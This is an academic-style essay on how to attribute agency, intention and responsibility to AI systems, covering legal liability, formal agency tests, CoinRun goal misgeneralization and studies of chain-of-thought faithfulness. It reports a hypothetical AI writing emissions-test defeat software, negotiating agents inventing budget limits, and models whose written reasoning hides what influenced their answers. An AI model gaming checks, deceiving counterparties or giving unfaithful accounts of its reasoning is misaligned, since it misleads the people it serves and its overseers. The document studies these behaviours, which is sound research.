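Nyholm's questions may not all have the same answer. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, imagines a car that one person can stop, another can update, and a third is best placed to monitor. Nyholm mentions an owner who sends a car to the grocery store while the manufacturer determines how it drives. If the car crashes on the way, the owner and the manufacturer will each have been using it for their own purposes, not working together.

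De Jong also discusses what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody but nobody is a suitable target. Deciding who will pay for the damage is easier than deciding who deserves blame. Making the manufacturer answerable for everything its cars do may seem unfair when the company could not have anticipated the crash. Dividing the blame among everyone involved is also difficult, because many separate groups may have developed the car's parts and software, and de Jong doubts that the shares would add up to the right total.

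It is not obvious that blame must be divided among the people who cause a harm together. If two people push a third off a bridge, each may deserve as much blame as if he had done it alone. De Jong argues more convincingly that we may know everyone's role and still be unable to tell who is responsible for what. But this difficulty does not depend on whether the car is an agent, since it also arises when a bridge collapses after several firms have worked on it.

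### The Volkswagen software

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that could detect emissions tests. The software turned on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and turned it off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) use this case to distinguish the causal agency of the software, which made a difference to what happened, from the intentional agency of the people involved. They call the combination triadic agency, because it involves whoever commissions a product, whoever designs it, and the product itself.

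The managers said the engineers had decided to use the software. But the managers had set the goals for the cars' performance and passing the test, and had created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report that they could not meet both. What each group was guilty of depends on what it intended or knew.

Under US law, a "defeat device" is one that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emissions controls. An engineer can check whether software does this without asking why anyone wrote it, but that check doesn't settle whether anyone committed fraud.

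Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and gives it the goal of passing the test without making the car more expensive. The AI writes much the same software and reports that it has succeeded. In their view, the AI has no intentions, so we should look at the people who commissioned and built it. The managers may have asked for a system that would solve problems, legally or not. The engineers who built the AI may have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or never asked whether it had to respect legal limits.

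They deny that the AI has intentions because they think intentions and computations are fundamentally different, though they concede that they cannot prove this. Their better reason for holding people responsible is that doing so motivates people to prevent harm. That reason does not depend on what intentions are, but it implies that there would be some point in holding an AI responsible if this ever changed its conduct. Whether being held responsible can change an AI's conduct is a question about its functions.

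### Legal rules that require a guilty mind

Some legal rules apply only to people with a particular state of mind, which can make it hard to hold anyone liable for what a machine does. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that programmers and commanders would mostly escape criminal liability for the acts of fully autonomous weapons. A programmer might neither intend nor foresee a wrongful act. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. The subordinate must also have committed a crime, which a robot without the necessary state of mind could not do, so the robot's lack of intentions may protect the commander from liability.

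The American law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two approaches that courts already use in other cases. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actual person was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would use these approaches to hold people and companies liable, since they do not regard the programs themselves as responsible.

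Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents some. If the man is a public figure, US law requires him to show that whoever defamed him knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model has no such state of mind, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its makers took reasonable care in designing, training and testing it, as a court might ask about a badly designed product. The person who asked does have intentions, so the ordinary rules largely apply if he publishes the answer. Ayres and Balkin would treat him as having the required state of mind if he worded his question to get something defamatory, whether or not it was true.

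Ayres and Balkin defend holding the makers of an AI to a stricter standard than a human speaker. They argue that requiring proof of a guilty mind protects human liberty, because people who fear being sued for an honest mistake may say less, whereas a program has no such fear. However, the program's makers can fear being sued, and they might make it refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin answer this objection only in part, saying that the standard should not depend on whether we are protecting speakers or listeners.

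An objective standard is also more acceptable for deciding who pays than for deciding who goes to prison. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts already treat intent as a practical tool more than as a fact about someone's inner life. In contract law, for example, a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm had to honour it, although he said he had been joking. They cite Ayres and Balkin as holding that AI cannot have intentions, but the two proposals are similar in practice. Both hold human beings responsible, and both would sometimes treat a program's conduct as intentional. In criminal law, Gervais and Nay would ask whether the people who deployed the machine consciously disregarded a serious risk, rather than attribute guilt to the machine itself.

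Gervais and Nay report two experiments to show what those people can be expected to know. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to set up a working server while files went missing and settings became corrupted. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents used tactics such as claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions. The evidence is preliminary, because an AI coding tool designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human guidance. But if the results hold up, a firm that knows of them and lets such an agent negotiate for it can hardly claim to be surprised when the agent deceives someone.

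### Scores and legal status

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring "functional intentionality", meaning how far a system behaves as though it acts on purpose. They score it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without being told to), temporal commitment (persisting over time) and coherence. The average gives a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 beginning at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. In their example, a system that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, and they recommend that a lawyer approve the key clauses.

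The average can hide a low score on the dimension that matters most. A system that scores 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight also averages 3.0, although it anticipates nothing. Chiappetta and Mahari do suggest different safeguards for different dimensions, and they describe the test as an unvalidated proposal. They intend it to show how closely people should supervise a system, and they leave legal liability with humans.

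In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the ability to create, change or end legal rights and duties through one's actions. Companies have legal agency, although philosophers dispute whether they are moral agents. Fourie suggests that we might one day give a sufficiently capable AI system some legal agency, even if it is not a moral agent, while still holding its developers, owners and users responsible.

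Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulating AI agents. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she notes that companies, Hindu idols and rivers have always exercised their legal personality through human officeholders, whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have nobody in that position. Fourie acknowledges that it would be hard to decide how such an agent could bear duties and what should happen if it broke them. Until someone solves this problem, giving it legal agency would do little for the people it harms.

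### Whose intention matters

The collision in Mountain View raises several questions of responsibility, and they need different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who could have stopped the car? | The controls, and who had access to them |
| Was the software reasonably safe around buses? | Tests of the software, judged against a standard of care |
| Did anyone knowingly take an unreasonable risk? | What the engineers and the test driver knew |
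| Did anyone mean the car to hit the bus? | What those people intended |
| Should we blame the car itself? | Whether it could understand criticism and respond to it |

The first question is about functions alone, and so is the second once a court or legislature has chosen the standard. The third and fourth are about people's states of mind, to which Anscombe's and Davidson's accounts apply without difficulty. We can answer all four without deciding whether the Lexus intended anything. The last question is about the car, but Nyholm's functional test for responsible agency is enough to answer it, because the car could not discuss its conduct at all.

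The machine's own intentions matter in fewer cases, such as when we ask whether it and its user acted together, or when a commander's liability depends on whether his subordinate committed a crime. A legislature could deal with the second case by making it an offence to deploy a weapon recklessly, whether or not the weapon can commit crimes. Gervais and Nay favour careful use of offences of this kind.

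Testing a machine's functions also changes what its makers know. An engineer who has watched a simulated car pull out in front of a bus a hundred times, and releases the software anyway, is more to blame than one who tested it thoroughly and found no problem. This might tempt a company not to test. But Gervais and Nay note that courts can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, so a company that refuses to run an obvious test may be no better off than one that runs it and ignores the result.

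## Formal tests for agents and for intentions, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, computer scientists have proposed exact tests for whether a system is an agent and for what it intends. Many of them work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a reward. The program's policy is the rule it ends up with, which gives an action for each situation.

### Goals against fixed rules

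The intentional stance works on a system if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as having goals. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation. They call a system an agent if it is best described by what it is trying to achieve, and a device if it is best described by a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs.

Suppose we have watched a system for a while. Let *G* be the probability that goal-seeking would have produced exactly this behaviour, averaged over all the goals we are considering. Let *D* be the same average for fixed rules. If we thought at the outset that the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device, Bayes' rule gives:

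P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it might be heading for any of the balloons, and it usually takes the best step but sometimes a wrong one. If it is a device, it responds only to what is in the square ahead of it and to its own last move. Six things can be ahead and there are four possible last moves, so there are 24 situations. A fixed rule gives one of four moves for each situation, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion.

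When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, *G* was about 12 in a million and *D* about 13 in a billion, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, that probability was less than one in a hundred million. The triangle still counted as goal-seeking when it took a roundabout path to the blue balloon, in 66 steps instead of 36.

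The test also classified the triangle as a device when it turned each time it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues remark that such a system seems to lose its agency once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", even though it is tempting to say that it wants to avoid walls. Their calculation does not quite support this claim about lost agency, because the only goals they included were the four balloons. It is good evidence that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, but it does not compare the fixed rule with the goal of avoiding walls.

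The calculation also allows only two explanations, even when both are bad. It gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although neither kind of explanation predicted the movement well.

Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system is an agent depends on what the observer knows and can compute. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near its setting" are about equally simple. They contrast it with a part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that chooses a move from the position on the board without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be a very long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. On this approach, a system can be an agent even if it contains nothing like a plan.

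### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If the pipe were wider, a plumber who knew about the change would choose a bigger plug, but the rock would stay the same size.

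The change has to be in the policy. A thermostat that turns on the furnace when the room cools has changed what it is doing, but it still follows the same rule.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

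*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3, so it should go right. If an experimenter then lowers *q* to 0.1, going left gives it a 0.7 chance, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch once it has had enough trials to learn this. It will also switch if *q* stays at 0.9 and the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips.

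Two further experiments help to establish the mouse's goal. In one, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the other, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice of direction have no effect. If the choice then stops changing with the location of the cheese, the mouse had been choosing its direction for the effect that choice would have, and Kenton and colleagues count the choice as a decision.

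The method finds the decision and the goal together, which is a problem for anyone who wants to establish that something is an agent before asking why it acts. Kenton and colleagues also describe agents as systems moved by reasons. But the experimenter changes only the ice and the cheese and records only where the mouse goes, so someone who thinks that acting for a reason takes more than this can accept the results and reject the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and calls it functional. It notes that AI researchers generally use looser conditions for agency than those that apply to human beings.

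The thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy will not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

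Including the creation process makes the test too easy for ordinary artefacts to pass. Toolmakers would have designed a different hammer if nails were made of glass, so a hammer and its makers together count as an agent, but only because the makers are agents. Including the creation process is more informative for reinforcement learning, where training adapts the policy without anyone rewriting it.

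Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies the agents in a system, given certain assumptions. Every agent must make the best available choice in every situation the experimenter can create, and must not switch between equally good choices for no reason. Only decisions may respond to changes in the way the method tests for. Because the proof assumes this, it does not show that whatever responds in this way is an agent. They acknowledge that under weaker assumptions the method may find decisions that are not there.

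### What an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

A burst pipe was one test of what Anscombe's man at the pump intended. Another would be to tell him that the house's tank will fill whether he pumps or not. If he then sees no point in pumping, he was pumping to fill the tank.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this second check into a definition. Suppose an agent does *a*, which brings about an outcome *o*. In the simplest version, the agent intended to cause *o* if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about *o*. The definition covers the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action.

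The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons and none is enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, but who would not give for any one of these reasons alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Their revised test therefore allows a whole set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, but requires that no smaller set would do. The three benefits pass, but the mailing list does not, because the set works without it.

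In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and *U* how good the result is for the agent. *Y* is a set of outcomes that includes *o*. The central condition is:

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with the outcomes in *Y* fixed as π would have made them]

Here E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. If the right-hand side is at least as great as the left, the agent's reason for preferring π to π′ was to bring about the outcomes in *Y*.

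### A robot that crushes a flower bed

A hypothetical delivery robot can take one of two routes. On the short route, it always delivers the parcel, which is worth 10 to the robot, and always crushes a flower bed, which is worth 0. On the long route, it delivers the parcel with probability 0.6 and crushes nothing. The robot takes the short route. The table gives each route's expected value under different guarantees about what happens on the long route.

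| Guaranteed on the long route | Short route | Long route | Is the long route as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | No |
| A crushed flower bed | 10 | 6 | No |
| A delivered parcel | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | 10 | Yes, but delivery alone is enough |

So the robot intended to deliver the parcel and did not intend to crush the flowers, though it did both by driving along the same path. Anscombe and Davidson would say much the same of a human courier, at least if he had not noticed the flowers. His driving was intentional under the description "delivering a parcel" but not under the description "crushing flowers". If he knew about the flowers and did not care, the law might find that he intended to crush them. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which requires wanting the outcome, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. Ward and colleagues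 define only direct intent.

The result depends on the values. If crushing flowers were worth 5 to the robot, its movements would be the same, but the short route would be worth 15. Guaranteeing delivery would raise the long route's value only to 10, and guaranteeing crushed flowers only to 11. Guaranteeing both would raise it to 15, so the robot would have intended both.

Ward and colleagues' full definition covers what an agent intends in a particular setting, meaning one way in which matters of chance can turn out. It also requires the set of settings with a guarantee to be as small as possible. Suppose the long route fails only when a gate is shut, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing delivery only when the gate is shut is then enough to make the long route worth 10. The robot therefore intentionally causes the delivery when the gate is shut but not when it is open, although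 it takes the same route both times and may know nothing about the gate.

This condition is meant to exclude luck. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and benefits when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running. The program did not intend him to "watch" in his sleep, since that would have happened whatever it recommended. In the robot's case, the condition seems to exclude too much. If we compare the short route only with staying in the depot, which never delivers anything, someone would have to guarantee delivery in both settings, so the robot intends delivery in both. But the robot's intentions then depend on which alternatives we include.

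Nobody can look up what a delivery is worth to a real robot, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition based on behaviour alone. It requires only that the system change its policy when someone fixes the outcome. An engineer could arrange for the parcel to arrive anyway, give the robot this information, and see whether it still takes the short route. It might, because both routes are now worth 10. Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions agree if the system always chooses the best policy and switches whenever the alternative is equally good. A small penalty for battery use on the short route would break the tie and make the second assumption unnecessary here.

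Fixing an outcome can also change something else that affects the system's behaviour. In one test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful.

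Both definitions assume that the agent chose what it did. Davidson's unnerved climber did not choose to loosen his grip. If we model that as a choice, he intended to be rid of the weight under both definitions, since holding on would have been just as good if it had also removed the weight. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a man on his way to kill his uncle is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. They reply that the man did not know who the pedestrian was. That reply does not apply to the climber, who knew exactly what letting go would do.

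Kenton's test would not help with Davidson's climber either. If letting go could not have removed the weight, the thought of it would not have unnerved him, and he would have held on. So his grip depended on what letting go would achieve, even though he did not decide to let go. Neither formal definition resolves Davidson's difficulty about the right kind of cause.

### The coin at the end of the level

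CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on 100,000 levels. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall, and the program became good at getting there.

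At that stage, "it goes for the coin" and "it goes as far right as it can" described the program equally well. Watching it play a million more levels of the same kind would not have helped to choose between them. Scheffler had raised this difficulty for goals in general, and the frog that snaps at pellets is another example of it.

The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The program avoided enemies and obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, so it was not using its skills to get the coin.

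Counting coins would have misleadingly suggested moderate success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment the trained program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained program ran past coins that were not in its way, and the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"As far right as it can" could still have meant "to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. The program reached it 114 times and went through every time. This favours "moves right" over "moves to the wall", but it doesn't rule out other descriptions, such as "moves away from where it started". A level that doubled back on itself would distinguish that description from "moves right".

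The program also had a part called the critic, which estimated how many points a situation would lead to and guided the rest of the program during training. Its estimates were highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, and were much the same with or without a coin in view. Someone who examined the critic would have concluded that the program's goal was to reach the wall, but the program's behaviour showed otherwise.

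The experimenters could also change the history that produced the program, which a biologist cannot do with a frog. When they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the resulting program was much more likely to go for the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that a program trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere.

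These results fit Kenton and colleagues' distinction between a frozen policy and the training process. The training process responded to where the coins were, but the first program it produced did not. Two investigators may therefore report different goals without disagreeing. One who studies the training process will report that the goal was the coin, and one who studies the finished program will report that the goal was to move right.

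Ward and colleagues conclude that the first program did not intend to get the coin, because it kept going to the end of the level even when a coin was directly in front of it. This conclusion is reasonable, but their definition requires a guarantee that the program will get the coin whatever it does, and putting a coin in its way does not quite guarantee that.

Orseau's test would not have revealed the problem. Langosco and colleagues tried it on made-up paths on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the paths were an agent's, both when they led reliably to the place where the goal used to be and when they led to the goal wherever it was. The test can show that a system is pursuing a goal, but not that the goal is the one its makers wanted. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to choose sensible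 starting probabilities for the possible goals.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and hold that each needs a choice:

- Where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The boundary round a person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
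- Which variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions. Kenton and colleagues say themselves that finding an agent is relative to this choice.
- What makes a goal meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees fits the goal of sending that signal, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill.
- Which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A policy that gives different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the policy does.

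They describe the argument as purely philosophical and have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically.

The argument shows that some choice of frame is necessary, but not that the choice is arbitrary, which Abel and colleagues also claim. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground. Once we choose, her speed is a matter of fact, and the ground is the better choice for working out when she will arrive. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but they mention predictive power as one possibility, which would already rule out the rock's supposed goal.

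Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency belong to a perspective rather than to the system, so that it could not be an objective feature of anything. The example of speed suggests that a feature can depend on a perspective and still be objective. They also think that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, since a good poker player may lose through bad luck, and systems that behave alike may work very differently inside.

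Their own proposal divides systems into three classes. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, so their response can also depend on past inputs, but the way they process information is fixed. In class III, the system's own activity changes how it processes information. They hold that only class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

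The three approaches give different verdicts on the same systems:

| | A simple thermostat | A trained policy that no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | On the borderline | An agent, if goals predict it better than fixed rules do |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, except together with its designers | Generally not an agent, except together with its training |
| Kagan and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent, because its way of processing information is fixed |

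Kagan and colleagues' classification still depends on a choice of frame. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineering term for control that only switches fully on or off. The difference may be that the second kind keeps track of whether the heating is already on. If so, the class depends on whether we count the switch as part of the thermostat's memory. Class III raises the same difficulty as Michie's matchbox machine, which uses a fixed rule to change its rules for playing.

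Papers from 2026 also differ on what to measure. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes goal-directedness to be a system's tendency to maintain the conditions for its own survival, and contrasts this with a target that a designer has assigned. By that standard, the CoinRun program did not have the coin, the wall or the right-hand end as a goal, and the experiments on it would still be valid but would be about something less than agency. Even a system that maintains itself falls short of agency in the paper's strong sense if it only recovers from disturbances and does not anticipate them.

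The scores for functional intentionality avoid some of this disagreement. Chiappetta and Mahari, who proposed them, treat the result as something designers can control, for example by limiting a system's memory or how far ahead it plans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a September survey of such measures, sets out their scoring levels. A system with no representation of a goal gets 0 for purpose, and scorers test whether a system's goal stays the same when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. The first CoinRun program went right wherever the coin was, so it might do well on stability, but a scorer who took its goal to be the coin would give it a low mark. The top score for volition goes to a system that sustains "endogenous, self-directed agency across contexts", so a scorer needs some other way of recognising agency before awarding that score.

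## Language-model agents that give reasons for what they do, 2023 to 2026

Formal tests involve observing a system from outside, or changing its surroundings to see what it does. They don't involve asking it why it acted, which is the most ordinary way to find out why somebody did something. The Lexus in Mountain View could not understand or answer a question about why it was steering left. A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, can at least answer. Companies now connect such models to software tools and give them tasks with many steps, and the industry calls the result an "AI agent". It typically writes out its reasoning, runs a command, reads the result and continues. If someone asks it why it deleted a file, it may reply that the file was a duplicate and the disk was nearly full. Anscombe's question "Why?" calls for an answer of this form.

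Before language models, engineers had to explain a machine's actions themselves. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a way to do this for programs whose workings are opaque. For each situation, the method scores each desire that an observer might attribute to the program, and it attributes the corresponding intention when the score reaches a threshold. An engineer can then answer "Why are you taking this action now?" without an explanation from the program.

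The method draws on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who distinguishes three ways of explaining intentional behaviour. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work. We can explain this by giving her reason (she wanted to save money), the history behind that reason (her parents brought her up to be thrifty), or what made the trip possible (the buses were running). An AI agent can produce all three kinds of explanation, but its fluency does not show that any of them is true.

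### Floridi, van Lier and other positions

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined artificial agents without mentioning beliefs. Floridi took a similar view of ChatGPT in 2023. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier quotes his claim that we have "liberated agency from intelligence". A chatbot can write a competent letter of complaint without understanding what a complaint is. Floridi, who asks first what a system can do, considers this a new form of agency.

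Van Lier objects that in 2023 a model did not produce a useful text by itself. A user had to think of a good prompt, check the result and correct it. She borrows Nyholm's idea of collaborative agency and concludes that the user and the model wrote the letter together, and that intelligence was still involved because the user understood it. This fairly described how people used chatbots at the time, and she limited her claim to systems of that time. The description is much less suited to an agent that works for days without supervision.

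She also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. She cites a passage in which he and Sanders define an agent as something that produces an effect on its environment, and accept that this definition doesn't distinguish a man called Jan from an earthquake. But they start from this definition and then add the requirement that an agent can change the rules by which it responds, and it is hard to see how an earthquake could do that.

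Van Lier would ask first whether anything is up to the system. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, she holds that an animal settles how it does things. It has to eat before long, but it can decide when to eat and which way to go for food. She adds Edmund Husserl's idea that an agent behaves in stable patterns from which it can always depart. She leaves open whether language models qualify. It is a weak reason to say that anything is up to them that they choose words partly at random, according to probabilities learned in training, because a loaded die also has stable odds and unpredictable results. She also asks whether a model can choose not to respond, which seems a more useful question because an investigator can look for cases where one refused.

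Barandiaran and Almendros deny that current language models are agents. According to Fourie, they apply the conditions for agency that Barandiaran earlier proposed for simple organisms, which concern how a system maintains and regulates itself. A language model would have trouble meeting these conditions because its files go on existing when nobody runs it, engineers decide where one copy ends and another begins, and a bad answer does not directly endanger the model. Barandiaran and Almendros ask first how the system is organised, so nothing it writes about its reasons could change their verdict. Even if they are right, an engineer may still need to know why the model did one thing and not another.

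According to Fourie, Leonard Dung describes agency by five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He first asks how much of each a system has, rather than giving a single verdict. A chatbot that answers one question at a time might score low on planning, while an agent that works on a program for a week might score high. "Intentionality" could mean that a system's states are about something or that it acts on purpose, and a system might score differently on the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also draw up profiles, but they leave out intentionality and use autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity.

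### List on the best explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, comes closest to Anscombe and Davidson because he makes intentional agency the first of three conditions for free will. The others are that the system has alternatives to choose from and that its intentional states control what it does. To find out whether a system is an intentional agent, he would ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as acting on beliefs and desires.

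This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett sometimes held that being an agent is nothing more than being predictable in this way. List treats this predictability only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not itself the ability to drive.

One objection is that a language model may give different answers to different people, so its answers do not reflect stable beliefs. List replies with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann that a model trained only to predict text may predict better if it has an accurate internal map of the world, just as a person travelling from Prague to Toronto plans better with true beliefs about the route. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times. This finding does not yet show that the models use the information,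 but List is right to treat the question as largely one for experiment.

List adds that the demand for explainable AI gives designers a reason to build systems with stable states that resemble beliefs and goals. He does not discuss the risk that language models can give convincing explanations in terms of beliefs and goals for behaviour that had quite different causes. They can explain almost anything this way because they have learned from an enormous number of sentences in which people explain themselves. If we count a good explanation as evidence of agency, we have to make sure that it seems good for some reason other than the model's skill at writing explanations.

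### Reasons written before and after

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. An agent can also give its reasons afterwards, when someone asks why it acted.

The later answer is usually weaker evidence, although it looks more like an answer to Anscombe's question. If someone asks an agent why it deleted a file an hour ago, the model can read in its record of the task that it deleted the file and what it wrote just before, but so could anyone else who had the record. The answer is therefore like the detective's record in Anscombe's shopping example. If it does not match what the agent did, the mistake is in the answer.

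Reasoning written beforehand is more like the shopping list. If an agent writes that it will delete the duplicate and then deletes the original, the mistake is in what it did. But an agent may also ignore what it wrote, as a shopper may leave the list in his pocket and buy what he always buys. In that case we can't learn from the list why he bought butter, even if butter is on it.

Whether the shopper followed his list is a question about causes, as is Davidson's question of whether a driver who raised his arm was signalling or waving. A model may likewise have both a good argument for an answer and a hint from the user about which answer they expect. If its output includes only the argument, we still do not know which one produced the answer.

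List's account of control suggests a way to test whether written reasoning makes the difference to an answer. He holds that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. Researchers can test the first condition by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too, and the second by keeping the reasoning, changing something irrelevant, and seeing whether the answer stays the same.

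### Experiments on written reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the output. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that come close to the first half of List's test. The experimenters cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after someone replaces a correct step with a wrong one, it was probably not relying on that step. *Lie to Me* also reports that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured.

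In other experiments, researchers add a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question in chemistry. The experimenter asks the question again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, and follows such hints on enough other questions to rule out chance, the professor's opinion caused the switch. The experimenter then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor. If it contains only arguments about chemistry, it omits the cause. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) draws the general conclusion that a model's written reasoning doesn't always include what influenced its answer.

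How often models mention using a hint varies widely. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on 445 logic puzzles. According to *Lie to Me*, it mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 per cent of the time. This suggests that whether a model mentions an influence depends partly on whether the influence seems good or bad. A test with only harmful hints would have made the model's reasoning look almost completely candid.

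The low figure should be interpreted carefully, however. If the model would have solved a puzzle anyway, a helpful hint may not have affected its answer, and leaving the hint out of its explanation would not be unfaithful. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare the model's answers with and without the hint.

*Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32b and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) were substantially more faithful than models without that training. But the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which tested whether the models would go along with the user.

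*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints, and found it in answers to naturally worded questions. In one pattern, a model has a systematic bias that it never mentions, and it writes a justification for whatever answer the bias produces. For example, a model biased toward answering "yes" might agree that one river is longer than another and, when asked separately, that the second is longer than the first, giving a plausible argument each time. In the other pattern, a model uses clearly illogical reasoning to simplify a problem. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful but still produced some unfaithful reasoning.

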